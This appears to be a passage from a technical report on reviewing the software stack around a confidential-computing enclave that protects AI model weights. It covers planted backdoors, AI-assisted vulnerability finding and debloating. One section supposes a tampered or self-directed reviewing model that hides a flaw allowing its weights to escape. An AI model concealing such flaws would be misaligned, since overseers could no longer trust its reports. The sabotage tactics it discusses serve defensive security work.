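| 630 | measured in a project | 11 | 21 | 0.8 |
| 750 | fastest speed in Russell | 9 | 18 | 0.7 |

The low estimates in the bottom rows are misleading. Russell's inspectors found less than a quarter as many errors per line at 750 lines an hour as at 150, so a review that takes 9 reviewer-years instead of 44 is much weaker.

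Even 1,500 hours a year is a high estimate of one person's reading time. The usual rule for inspections limits a session to two hours because attention fades. *ReviewRanker* (2023) cites research in which Microsoft developers spent about four hours a week on review and open-source developers five. Four hours a week is roughly 200 hours a year, and at that pace 250 people would need a year to read 10 million lines.

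A group of ten full-time readers would need more than three years to read the code once at the guideline speed. By the time they finished, Linux would have gained another 7 million lines. Even if they froze the kernel version, they would still have to judge how each security fix interacts with code that a colleague read two years before.

Having two people read each line of one year's growth in PyTorch would take under three reviewer-years, which a large AI developer could easily pay for. This estimate assumes that the existing millions of lines are already trustworthy, and it leaves out edited lines. Linux gains 2.2 million new lines a year, so the same review would take about 15 reviewer-years each year. Neither estimate includes NVIDIA's closed libraries.

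Sensible reviewers start with the code that handles the weights or communicates with the outside, and they skim machine-generated tables. This works well for accidental flaws, which tend to cluster in complicated code, and carefully reading a sample also gives some idea of how many remain elsewhere.

A sample is much weaker evidence about a single planted flaw. The chance of catching one is the share of the code read, multiplied by the chance that the reader notices the flaw. Ten people reading full time for a year at 200 lines an hour cover 3 million lines, or 6.5% of the 46 million. If they notice half the flaws in the code they read, they have about a 3% chance of finding one flaw that could be anywhere. Reading the riskiest code first improves the odds, unless whoever planted the flaw guessed where they would look and put it elsewhere.

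### Accidental flaws in the serving stack

The inference stack is public enough to show what ordinary review lets through. In 2025 and early 2026, researchers and maintainers disclosed serious flaws in most of its layers:

- PyTorch's maintainers announced in April 2025 that a malicious model file could run code on the machine that loaded it, even when the user chose the loading option that the documentation recommended as safe. That option dates from late 2022 and the fix from January 2025, so the flaw may have been public for about two years.
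- vLLM had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 in an optional component for moving data between servers. Anyone who could reach the component over the network could run code. It was present in releases from December 2024 until April 2025, about four months.
- In November 2025, vLLM's maintainers disclosed that a user could corrupt the server's memory by sending specially built input in place of text. Releases had the flaw for about two months.
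- Early in 2026 they disclosed that a crafted video could let an attacker take over a server running a model that accepts video. Part of the problem lay in a decoding library that vLLM uses. The affected versions go back about nine months.
- Triton, NVIDIA's own inference server, had a chain of flaws through which an outsider without a password could take control. The security company Wiz published them in August 2025. NVIDIA listed every version before that summer's fix as affected, without naming the release that introduced them.
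- Quarkslab, a French security firm, showed in October 2025 how two bugs in NVIDIA's open kernel modules let an ordinary program read and write kernel memory. The source of those modules had been public since 2022, so the bugs could be up to three years old.

Most of these flaws would let an attacker run code inside the confidential virtual machine. With the Quarkslab bugs, any compromised program there, even one unrelated to the model, could reach the decrypted weights.

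The memory-corruption flaw in vLLM is the most instructive for reviewers because it came from two pieces of code that could each pass a competent review on their own. vLLM relied on PyTorch to check certain compressed arrays for consistency, and PyTorch 2.8 turned that check off by default. To catch the flaw, a reviewer of the PyTorch change would have needed to know how vLLM handles untrusted input, and a reviewer of the vLLM code would have needed to know about the new default.

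Copying code also spreads mistakes. In November 2025, Oligo Security reported that several inference projects, including vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, had adopted the same unsafe way of receiving Python objects over a network. The code was nearly identical, and reviewers in separate projects had let it through.

This list doesn't show that review in these projects is worthless. It contains only failures, because nobody publishes the flaws that reviewers stop before release. The flaws in vLLM were short-lived partly because people were looking and the maintainers fixed what they found, but also because the code was only months old.

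Flaws in older code stay hidden for longer. Wu and Lu's *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* describes a Linux patch that appeared to fix an error in counting references to a device but caused the kernel to free the same memory twice. The flaw stayed in Linux for five years. The researchers collected 138 registered Linux vulnerabilities introduced by minor fixes of under 30 lines each, which they put at 9.8% of the Linux vulnerabilities they could trace to a patch. The people who wrote these patches meant well, and the maintainers had very little code to read.

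### Flaws that someone planted

More reading reduces the number of accidental flaws. But someone who plants a flaw needs only one to go unnoticed, and can put it where he expects readers to be tired, unfamiliar with the code or absent.

The best-documented case is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that almost every Linux distribution installs and that a guest operating system would normally include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches in late 2021. One overworked volunteer maintained the project, and over the next two years the newcomer took on more of the work and gained the right to publish releases. In February 2024 the newcomer released a version with hidden code that, on some systems, let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard service for logging in remotely.

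Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the XZ backdoor on 29 March 2024, five weeks after its release. He found it by investigating why SSH logins on a test machine took about half a second too long, not while reviewing XZ. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but hardly any of the stable releases that most servers run.

Faster reading would not have prevented the review failure in this case. Jia Tan was both an author and an approver, so he could accept his own changes. The packages he published also differed from the project's public repository, so someone who had read every line of the repository would not have seen everything that users were installing. If an AI developer had built its guest image from those packages, the hardware would still have attested the image correctly.

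The best-known deliberate test of what Linux maintainers would catch, and the most criticized, is a 2020 experiment by Wu and Lu at the University of Minnesota. They looked for places in the kernel that were one step away from a use-after-free bug, in which a program goes on using memory it has already given back. They then wrote three patches, each under five lines, that fixed a real minor fault but also completed the bug, and emailed them to the kernel developers. According to *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work* (Wu and Lu, 2020), they waited for a maintainer to reply that a patch looked good, then immediately pointed out the bug and supplied a correct version.

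Sources disagree on what this experiment shows about reviewers. Wu and Lu present it as proof that such patches can get through. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later investigated and listed five patches that the researchers had sent in August 2020 under false identities. Kees Cook (2021) reproduces the list in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. According to Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota*, a less authoritative source, four of the five contained vulnerabilities, and maintainers rejected those four on their own initiative. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported the board's finding that none of the flawed code reached the main kernel. The experiment supports no particular success rate, because it involved so few patches and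 the two accounts of it are incompatible.

In a second measurement, often mistaken for the first, Wu and Lu compared use-after-free bugs that maintainers had blocked during review with those that had entered the kernel between January 2015 and August 2020. Maintainers caught 56.6% of the bugs in the baseline group but only 19.4% of those that depended on several tasks running at the same time. The bugs were accidental, and the researchers treat the figures as upper limits because some bugs that got through are still undiscovered.

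Those rates give a rough estimate of how often repeated attempts would succeed. If reviewers stop 56.6% of attempts and judge each one independently, at least one of three gets through 82% of the time. The true figure would be lower if a rejected patch makes reviewers suspicious of its author, and higher if an attacker picks the kind of code where reviewers do worst.

The closest thing to a clean test of code review probably comes from a graduate course in computer security. Pairs of students had two weeks to plant a flaw in a demonstration voting program of about 2,000 lines. Each pair then had a week to audit two versions that other pairs had altered. They knew the original program but could not compare the versions by machine. Two pairs audited each version.

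Both pairs found the flaw in about two cases out of three, and at least one pair found it in every case but one. Some of the students also spotted suspicious code without working out what it did.

The auditors were students with other courses to attend, so professionals might do better. But the conditions were very favorable, because the auditors knew that somebody had planted a flaw, they knew the honest version of the program, and the code was short and well commented. An inference stack of 10 million lines is 5,000 times as long, and the people who approve it have no particular reason to believe it contains a flaw.

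### Deterrence and the record of who approved what

Code review can also deter sabotage. An engineer who knows that a colleague will read his code, and that the repository will record his name with it, may decide not to insert a deliberate flaw. If someone later finds one, investigators can use the record to see what other code he changed.

In 2003 someone slipped a small malicious change into a copy of the Linux source. Developers could easily have missed it by reading the code, but they noticed that it had not come through the project's normal channels. After the Minnesota affair, the kernel developers were able to find every change the university had contributed. They reviewed 435 changes and found 349 to be correct, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the stable versions of Linux, had banned the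 whole university from contributing. That is a real penalty for an academic group that depends on its reputation, and Wu and Lu withdrew their paper.

The re-examination also shows how the record falls short. Sharma reported in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* that it took about seven dozen developers. They missed an account that a visiting student had used to send four patches, which came to light only through the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). In open-source projects generally, names are weak evidence of who is behind a contribution. *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* examined 50,328 critical projects on GitHub and found that an attacker could abuse the way contributions are handled in 85.9% of them, for instance to make an account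 look more trustworthy than it is. It also found that 95.4% of the users had never cryptographically signed a change. "Jia Tan" had a long public record of useful work, and nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

An AI developer is in a better position with code its own staff write, because it knows its employees and can require them to sign every change and answer questions. For the much larger body of code that comes from Linux, PyTorch and vLLM, it relies on what those projects' maintainers know about their contributors.

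Even if every change could be traced to its author, deterrence depends on telling a planted flaw from a mistake. Of the 435 Minnesota changes, 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and 25 more had already needed a later correction. All 64 had passed normal review, and the board treated the great majority of the university's work as honest. When roughly one in seven ordinary contributions from a competent group contains an error, an error alone does not prove that its author planted it.

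Researchers who examined a Swiss online voting system in 2019 ran into this difficulty when they found that an authority inside the system could change votes and still produce a proof that appeared to verify. The University of Melbourne's *Researchers find trapdoor in SwissVote election system* reports that nothing in their analysis suggested anyone had introduced the flaw deliberately. But Computerworld's *NSW iVote could face renewed scrutiny after Swiss sVote flaw revealed* quotes their remark that for a real saboteur "the best method would be one that could be explained away as an accident".

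The record helps least when the suspect is one of the approvers. He knows which parts his colleagues read closely, may help choose who reviews his changes, and can approve someone else's flaw while pretending not to notice it. If discovered, he can say that most reviewers would have missed it too, and the figures from *Less is More* support that claim. Requiring two approvals helps somewhat, because he must then find an accomplice or get the flaw past an honest colleague, but that colleague may assume that somebody else is checking security.

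A good log may lead to a firing or a prosecution, but only after the weights have been copied, and neither undoes the copying. Someone who expects to be out of reach by then, or who acts for a government that will protect him, has little reason to fear a log.

It is better to have people review code as if its authors were hostile. Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner tried this with Pvote, a voting program they had designed to be easy to check. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) includes Wagner's description. The reviewers knew that a 100-line region contained at least one deliberate bug and that the authors might lie to them. To save time, the authors promised to be truthful only about things the reviewers could check for themselves, such as how Python behaves. The reviewers also had a document explaining in detail why the program should be secure.

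Approvers could adopt most of these rules now. They could reject any explanation from an author that they cannot verify, and they could assign someone outside the author's team to each sensitive file. But they could not easily reproduce a program small enough for a few people to read with that much suspicion, along with a written argument for its security to check it against.

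## AI models as code reviewers

A human inspector's attention fades after about two hours. A language model has no such limit, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once, so models might free the approvers from the constraint of human reading speed. Whether they do depends on whether the review is meant to find some of the flaws in the stack, show that none remain, or recognize a flaw that someone planted. Models have become very good at finding flaws, but there is much less evidence that they can rule flaws out or catch a saboteur.

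### Finding flaws in the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to look for security flaws in the latest Linux kernel. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), AI agents (models that use software tools and work through many steps on their own) first picked out the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security. These parts made up about 7% of the code, or 2.8 million lines according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI*. More agents reviewed them in 12 hours and listed 2,308 possible flaws. Others tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724 in 30 hours. The agents wrote working attacks for 948 distinct flaws, each of which gives an ordinary user root access. The run cost $1,213,430.

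A person reading 2.8 million lines at 200 an hour would need 14,000 hours, more than nine years of full-time work. The difference in cost is much smaller than the difference in time. OpenAI paid about 43 cents a line, which included writing the attacks and the patches. At that price, reviewing the 10 million lines in the earlier example would cost $4.3 million, or about $130,000 for each of the 33 years one person would need to read them. A developer would mainly save time, but would probably get a better review too, since the kernel's own reviewers had missed all 948 flaws.

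Root access inside a CVM would expose the weights too. But OpenAI's agents looked for ways an ordinary user of a desktop Linux system could gain root. A malicious host would instead attack through the CVM's virtual devices, so the approvers would need a separate search of the code that handles those devices.

Smaller teams find vulnerabilities with models that anyone can buy. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports about 200 distinct crashes in Linux, more than 20 of which now have entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. One flaw, which took one line to fix, was in the code that combines several network connections into one. It survived several rounds of review and continuous fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks) from January 2022 to March 2026. It appeared only if one thread was sending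 data at the moment another added a connection. Human maintainers did worst on this kind of flaw in Wu and Lu's figures. An AI agent found it by working out which functions could interfere with each other and steering the fuzzer towards them.

### Results closer to the weights

AI has also found flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts data on its way to the GPU. Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* quotes the security company AISLE, whose AI system found all twelve flaws that OpenSSL announced in January 2026. AISLE also takes credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities registered in 2025. AISLE is describing its own product, but the twelve flaws are public and OpenSSL has fixed them.

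*Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents PHOENIX, a tool that looks for broken assumptions between layers of PyTorch. Its agents summarize past PyTorch bugs, retrieve related code, and record how a tensor's properties, such as its shape and data type, pass from Python to C++ to the GPU kernels. A last agent checks whether each layer guarantees what the next one assumes. PHOENIX found 31 new bugs, and the fuzzers used for comparison missed 30 of them. PyTorch's maintainers have confirmed 26 of the bugs and merged 20 of the team's patches. The memory-corruption flaw in vLLM also came from a broken assumption between layers, but one of those layers was outside PyTorch, where PHOENIX does not look.

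Most other work on machine-learning libraries has looked for wrong answers more than security flaws. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) reports 31 bugs in PyTorch that cause no crash, seven of which only display a wrong message. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) reports 26 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, 18 of them confirmed. *Introducing ÆSIR*, from the security company Trend Micro, is closer to the approvers' concern. It reports that the company's AI system, overseen by experts, has found 21 registered vulnerabilities since mid-2025 in AI infrastructure from NVIDIA, Tencent and others.

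Finding dozens of bugs in PyTorch and hundreds in Linux doesn't show that PyTorch has fewer bugs, because PyTorch has been searched less thoroughly. The tool that found the 31 silent bugs, for example, used small models from 2024 and 2025. A search on the scale of OpenAI's would probably find many bugs in both PyTorch and vLLM.

### False alarms

A list of 2,308 possible flaws is no use to a small group if most of them are false positives. Published false-positive rates differ widely. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard of the flaws that its models find in open-source software, and has engaged six security firms to check them. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) describes BugStone, a tool that searches Linux for repeats of a known kind of mistake. PentesterLab (2026) reports the experience of a team that used agents to test web services.

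| Reported by | Code | Check | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | open-source projects, up to November 2026 | outside firms examined 6,376 findings | 94% |
| Help Net Security | Linux, October 2026 | agents tried to trigger 2,308 findings | 75% |
| *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* | Linux, 2025 | researchers examined 400 findings by hand | 62% |
| PentesterLab | web services, 2026 | not stated | 20%, or 40% after a second agent tried to disprove each finding |

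Anthropic's figure is the highest and needs the most careful interpretation. Its models have produced 37,966 candidates. The firms have examined about 17% of them, giving priority to those that look most severe, and 31,590 remain unchecked. The firms also count a flaw as valid if somebody had already reported it or if the maintainers will never fix it. Tom's Hardware complained in the spring that Anthropic's first claims rested on 198 manual reviews, but the sample is now more than 30 times larger, so that complaint is much weaker.

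OpenAI's agents failed to trigger 584 findings, and sources disagree about why. Punto Informatico calls them false positives, while TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* reports that faulty analysis by the model explains only 3% of them. TechRadar's version is plausible because in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced only 47% to 56% of 100 known Linux flaws, at an average cost of $4 to $5 each. A rule that drops every finding agents cannot reproduce will therefore drop some real flaws.

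A successful reproduction can also mislead. In an early run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different flaw from the one assigned. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan Gavitt, 2025) shows an agent that "confirmed" a break-in by printing a password file. Because of a quoting mistake in its command, the file came from the agent's own machine.

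Crashes and root access are unmistakable when they happen, but a logging routine that writes out slices of the weights would cause neither. It would run as written, and a person would still have to decide whether the server should be doing that.

### What a clean result is worth

When a model reports no flaws in some code, the approvers learn something only if they know how often it misses flaws. The security researcher Sean Heelan measured this in 2025 on a flaw he already knew about in Linux's file-sharing code. According to Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, OpenAI's o3 found it in 8 of 100 attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. If each o3 attempt independently has an 8% chance of finding the flaw, 36 attempts would find it at least once 95% of the time (1 − 0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.95). But Claude 3.5 Sonnet might never have found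 it, however many times it was run, and approvers could not have told its failure from a correct report that the code had no flaws.

Newer models miss far fewer flaws, but each has found some that its predecessors missed. In June 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI's security program had produced 24 attacks that give root access on Linux. In August it reported over 400 flaws that give such access in "a popular operating system kernel", which OpenAI did not name. By October the Linux total was 948. The searches surely differed in scope and budget, and the kernel gained some new code in between, but most of the flaws found by October were probably already there in June.

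According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with an older Claude model. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI unveiled in November, then found 81 more of high severity.

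OpenAI expects that within a few years frontier models will probably be able to find whatever vulnerabilities a project has. If that proves right, a clean result from such a model would be good evidence that few accidental flaws remain. One hint that the supply of flaws is finite came on 8 November, when Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true". But OpenAI's October search left 93% of the kernel unread. OpenAI also had its agents attack a hardened kernel with fewer exposed features. In 112 hours, for $32,936, they still produced 21 attacks that gave root access and 25 that leaked kernel information.

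### Planted flaws and closed binaries

A planted flaw that takes the form of an ordinary memory error is as easy to find as an accidental one, since the code is the same, and approvers can reject it without knowing why it is there. The results on Linux therefore partly apply to sabotage, but they are optimistic. A saboteur can choose the kind of flaw that models are bad at finding, and can buy access to many of the same models to see which flaws they find, so an approver should not tell whoever wrote a change exactly which reviewer will check it.

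*Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, by the software company Quesma, tested 26 models on compiled network programs of about 40 MB, such as web servers and proxies, in which Quesma had hidden backdoors. The models had standard reverse-engineering tools and had to detect the backdoor and point to where it was. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 49% of the time. Another reached 46% with no false alarms on clean programs, and a third also reached 49% but raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs.

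False alarms matter more when real backdoors are rare. Suppose the approvers scan 100 libraries, one of which has a backdoor. With a 17% false-alarm rate and an even chance of catching the backdoor, they would get about 17 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 35 would be real. The model that raised no false alarms would be far more useful, but Quesma's benchmark has only 33 tasks, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%.

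Quesma concluded that the approach wasn't ready for production, because models missed even fairly obvious backdoors. The best score in its tests rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026, so current models may well do better. The tests cover only compiled programs, so they don't measure how well models find deliberate flaws in source code that are written to look like mistakes.

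For closed software, though, approvers have only the compiled programs. The CUDA user-mode driver, at 28 MB, is slightly smaller than Quesma's targets. Before AI models, reading it would have taken rare specialists a long time. Bajaj and colleagues gave a model access to a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code, and the model found a memory flaw in a closed Apple driver that the researchers could reproduce. Once, when the decompiler was accidentally switched off, the model used a cruder tool and still found problems.

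A model can now examine parts of the stack that the approvers previously had to take on trust. It would have a harder time with NVIDIA's GPU firmware, which runs on the GPU's own processors, where testers cannot easily observe it. If the model finds a flaw there, the approvers cannot fix it themselves and can only report it to NVIDIA and wait for a new release. NVIDIA could run the same models on its own source code and share the findings. That would work better technically, but the approvers would again be relying on NVIDIA's word.

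### The code that models write

Models also increase the amount of code that needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. They met the target in the tenth month, by which time the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

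The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. About half of all changes got a human approval with no comment in both periods.

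Code quality did not visibly get worse. Developers did not revert a larger share of changes than before, and follow-up fixes were no more common after AI-written changes. He et al. say that these measures miss many defects and don't rule out a slow decline. The measures also miss sabotage, because developers don't revert a planted flaw they haven't noticed. The company adopted AI enthusiastically and set no limit on its AI spending, so other companies may see a smaller shift.

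Open-source projects, which supply most of the inference stack, show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI help were closed without any explicit review. It also found that contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, which a malicious newcomer could exploit.

An AI developer can hold its enclave code to a stricter standard than the rest of its software. But it should check that the two required approvals come from people who have read the change, because two approvals without comments also satisfy the rule.

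### Trusting the reviewing model

An AI developer would choose its strongest model as the reviewer, and that may be the model whose weights the enclave protects. That model has to run somewhere before it can review the enclave, so an older model or people must approve the enclave's first version.

An AI reviewer may also be untrustworthy. Someone who tampered with its training or instructions could make it overlook a particular flaw, and a model that had somehow acquired its own goals might not report a way for its weights to get out. The searches described above measured models' capability, so a high score would not reveal either problem.

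Approvers can limit the damage an untrustworthy model does by accepting its findings but not its assurance that the code is clean. They can test a reported flaw on a machine, so the worst the model can do by reporting flaws is waste people's time with false ones. A report that the code is clean depends entirely on the model's reliability, so it should not count as one of the two approvals.

Using several models from different companies helps somewhat. flyingpenguin (2026), a critic of Anthropic, writes that independent teams used cheaper models, including open-weight ones that anyone can run privately, to reproduce the flaws Anthropic chose to showcase. However, finding a flaw is easier after it has been announced. Three reviewers that each miss half of all flaws would together miss 12.5% if their misses were independent, but half if they all missed the same flaws. Models from different companies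 learn from much of the same public code, so the true figure is probably in between.

Comparing two reviewers' findings also gives an estimate of how many flaws remain. If one finds 60 flaws, the other finds 40, and 30 of these are the same, the usual estimate of the total is 60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80. Together they have found 70, which leaves about 10. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is false for planted flaws because they are designed to be hard to find.

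Anthropic describes human triage and review as the step that limits how many flaws it can report, and it sent 63% of its reports to maintainers without the outside firms' check. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws by 2 November. OpenAI reports 1,885 findings in 65 projects from a program that pairs models with expert reviewers, and says the projects have accepted 458 patches. The approvers of an enclave image can fix flaws faster, because they can patch their own copy or delete the faulty feature without waiting for anyone. But they must also review each patch, often written by a model, and a small group may not have the specialist needed to judge a fix to a timing flaw in the kernel.

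A model can also write a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. A small program can check the proof, so reviewers don't have to trust the model. This works only if someone has first specified exactly what the code must do.

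## Removing code the workload does not use

Reviewers, whether people or models, have less to do if the approvers first delete code the enclave never needs. PyTorch can train models as well as run them, and its ready-made packages support several generations of GPU, while an inference server may run only one language model on one kind of chip. Engineers call the unused code bloat, and removing it debloating.

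### Recording what runs and erasing the rest

Most of PyTorch's installed size, 93%, consists of shared libraries, which are files of compiled code that programs load when they need them. Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, present Negativa-ML, a tool that shrinks these libraries without needing their source code. It therefore also works on NVIDIA's closed cuBLAS and cuDNN. The process has five steps:

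1. An engineer runs the workload, for example by sending a prompt to the inference server, while the tool records every CPU function that the program calls.
2. The tool also records the GPU kernels. It cannot watch the GPU directly, but the first time the CPU launches a kernel, the CUDA driver has to look it up by name. The tool intercepts the lookup and notes the name.
3. The tool finds the recorded functions and kernels in the library files. NVIDIA does not publish the format of the GPU part, so the tool doesn't try to cut out single kernels. It works with whole elements, each of which holds a group of kernels compiled for one GPU architecture. It keeps an element only if it matches the GPU in use and contains at least one recorded kernel.
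4. It overwrites everything else with zeros and keeps the surviving code at its original memory addresses, so that calls between functions still work.
5. The engineer runs the same workload again and compares the output with the original.

Working with whole elements also solves a problem that step 2 creates. Some GPU kernels launch others without involving the CPU, so the tool never detects the names of the launched kernels. NVIDIA's compiler puts these kernels in the same group as the kernel that launches them, so they are all kept when the group is kept.

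In one test, a vLLM server ran Meta's 7-billion-weight language model Llama 2 on a single NVIDIA T4 GPU and loaded 170 shared libraries. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

| Contents of the 170 libraries | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | 3,884 MB | 48% | about 2,020 MB |
| CPU code | 724 MB | 68% | about 230 MB |
| CPU functions | 873,000 | 93% | about 61,000 |
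| GPU code | 1,901 MB | 72% | about 530 MB |
| GPU elements | 7,690 | 97% | about 230 |

Most of the remaining 2 GB is non-code content, such as data tables. The libraries held about 1,260 MB of this content, and the tool removed very little of it. The remaining code is about 760 MB, more than two-thirds of it for the GPU.

Of the GPU elements removed in the 97% cut, 89% were for architectures other than the T4, so a T4 could never have loaded them. They are mostly the same kernels compiled for other chips, so removing them does little to reduce the source a reviewer has to read. A developer who compiles PyTorch from source can leave out most of PyTorch's share of these elements without profiling, by naming a single architecture at build time.

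Only about 1,070 of the 7,690 elements were for the T4. The tool removed about 840 of these because the workload used none of their kernels, and kept 230. For a reviewer, the relevant reduction is about 78%.

Llama 2 on a T4 is also a small deployment by today's standards. On an H100, the tool removed 89% of the elements and left about 850. When Zhang and Ali-Eldin ran nine larger language models on a server with eight A100 GPUs, the tool removed 85% and left about 1,140, probably because splitting a model across GPUs takes more kernels. The tool still removed 93% of the CPU functions in all these tests.

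In each workload, a tenth of the libraries accounted for over 90% of the size reduction from removing unused code, while the median library lost only about a quarter of its CPU code. The most useful reduction for reviewers was in PyTorch's core GPU library, which went from 78,000 CPU functions to about 5,500.

### Deleting whole files from containers

An earlier study from the same group used a coarser method. Developers often ship machine-learning software as a container, which packages a program with the libraries and system files it needs. Zhang and colleagues examined 15 TensorFlow and PyTorch containers built from images from 2020 to 2022. They ran a model in each one, logged the program's requests to the operating system, and treated every file the program never opened as bloat.

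Unused files took up as much as 80% of a container's size and contained between 66% and 99% of its known vulnerabilities. Machine-learning packages were the main source of the unused bytes, but most of the vulnerabilities were in general-purpose packages. Deleting only the largest files would therefore leave many of the vulnerabilities in place.

The vulnerability figures overstate how much deletion protects the weights. A flaw in a file that no program opens cannot leak anything, although an intruder who already controls a program in the container might be able to use it. The figures also count only flaws that had already been published, and the images from 2020 were old enough to have many of them.

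File-level tools can also delete too much. Zhang and colleagues tried two of them. DockerSlim removed GPU libraries that the programs needed, which broke the containers. Cimplifier missed some of the files that complex workloads opened, until the researchers modified it.

### Smaller guest operating systems

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting with an empty base image and copying in only the libraries the enclave program requires. The developer should then remove any dependency that turns out to be unnecessary and audit the rest. This is better for approvers than deleting files from a full image, because someone chose to include each file and can be asked why.

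An empty base image leaves the operating system underneath unchanged. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that treating a whole virtual machine as the enclave adds the operating system and its services to the attack surface, and that a leaner enclave would avoid this. With NVIDIA's current GPUs, the enclave is normally a virtual machine, so developers try to make the guest as small as possible.

The usual way to shrink Linux is to change its build settings. The kernel has thousands of options, and a developer can turn off drivers, file systems and network protocols that the guest will never use, so that the compiler skips their source files. Unlike Negativa-ML's output, the result is an ordinary compiled program that a second party can reproduce from source, and the build produces an exact list of the files that went into it.

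A unikernel goes further by combining one application with only the operating system functions it needs, in a single image with no login and usually no shell. Distrust's *EnclaveOS* builds minimal Linux images of this general kind for enclaves. Its builds are reproducible, so approvers can check an image against its source.

Some small guests run without Linux. Microsoft has combined Hyperlight, its system for starting very small virtual machines, with Nanvix, a small kernel written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Nanvix provides over 150 of the standard system calls (requests to the kernel), enough to run Python and C++ programs without changes. Hyperlight assumes a trusted host and protects it from the guest, whereas an enclave has to protect the guest from the host. Using an NVIDIA GPU would also require porting NVIDIA's open Linux driver modules, which would not load into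 a kernel like Nanvix.

NVIDIA's own small guest keeps Linux. The company released it for production use in May 2026 as part of a reference design for running encrypted models in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. Kata Containers, the open-source project that provides the virtual machines, describes how the build works. A script first assembles a full Ubuntu file system, then compiles and signs NVIDIA's kernel modules there and installs the company's other packages. A second stage copies only the parts that the guest needs into a new, empty file system. The result has no package manager and few of the programs that a normal Ubuntu installation includes. It contains:

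- NVIDIA's kernel modules, user-mode driver libraries and command-line tools
- NVRC, a startup program that NVIDIA wrote for this purpose
- the Kata agent, which starts and stops containers inside the guest
- programs that fetch attestations and secrets
- BusyBox, which bundles many small Unix utilities into one program
- a placeholder container and a few configuration files

NVRC replaces the general-purpose program that starts services on a normal Linux system. It looks for NVIDIA GPUs, loads the kernel modules, sets up the GPU and writes a file that describes it for the containers. It then starts the Kata agent and keeps running to look after the GPU. According to NVIDIA, the guest uses a hardened version of Linux 6.18.5 and dm-verity, a kernel feature that checks each block of a disk against a known hash when a program reads it. If the host swapped a file after startup, reading that file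 would therefore cause an error.

Kata Containers lists these parts without their sizes. Most of the remaining code is probably the Linux kernel, the closed-source CUDA user-mode driver (28 MB) and the closed-source GSP firmware (up to 103 MB).

The small guest also omits the largest part of the stack. The guest later downloads and starts a container that holds CUDA's runtime and libraries, PyTorch and the inference server. Shrinking the guest's file system doesn't shrink that container, which could hold 4 GB of libraries.

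The boot measurements may not cover the container image, which holds most of the code. Confidential Containers, the open-source project behind NVIDIA's design, attests the guest's kernel and file system but not the contents of the container image, according to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), which proposes a competing design. NVIDIA lists signature checks on container images as a supported feature, so a developer can still control which container runs. But the approvers then have to vouch for the signing key and the container as well as the boot hash.

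The Kata agent is a small component, but it takes instructions from outside the guest, including instructions to start programs. Someone who could use it to open a shell in the server's container might be able to read the weights. NVIDIA's design therefore attaches a fixed policy that blocks commands the approvers have not allowed. Approvers should read the policy and the agent before almost anything else in the guest, however short they are.

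### What is left to review

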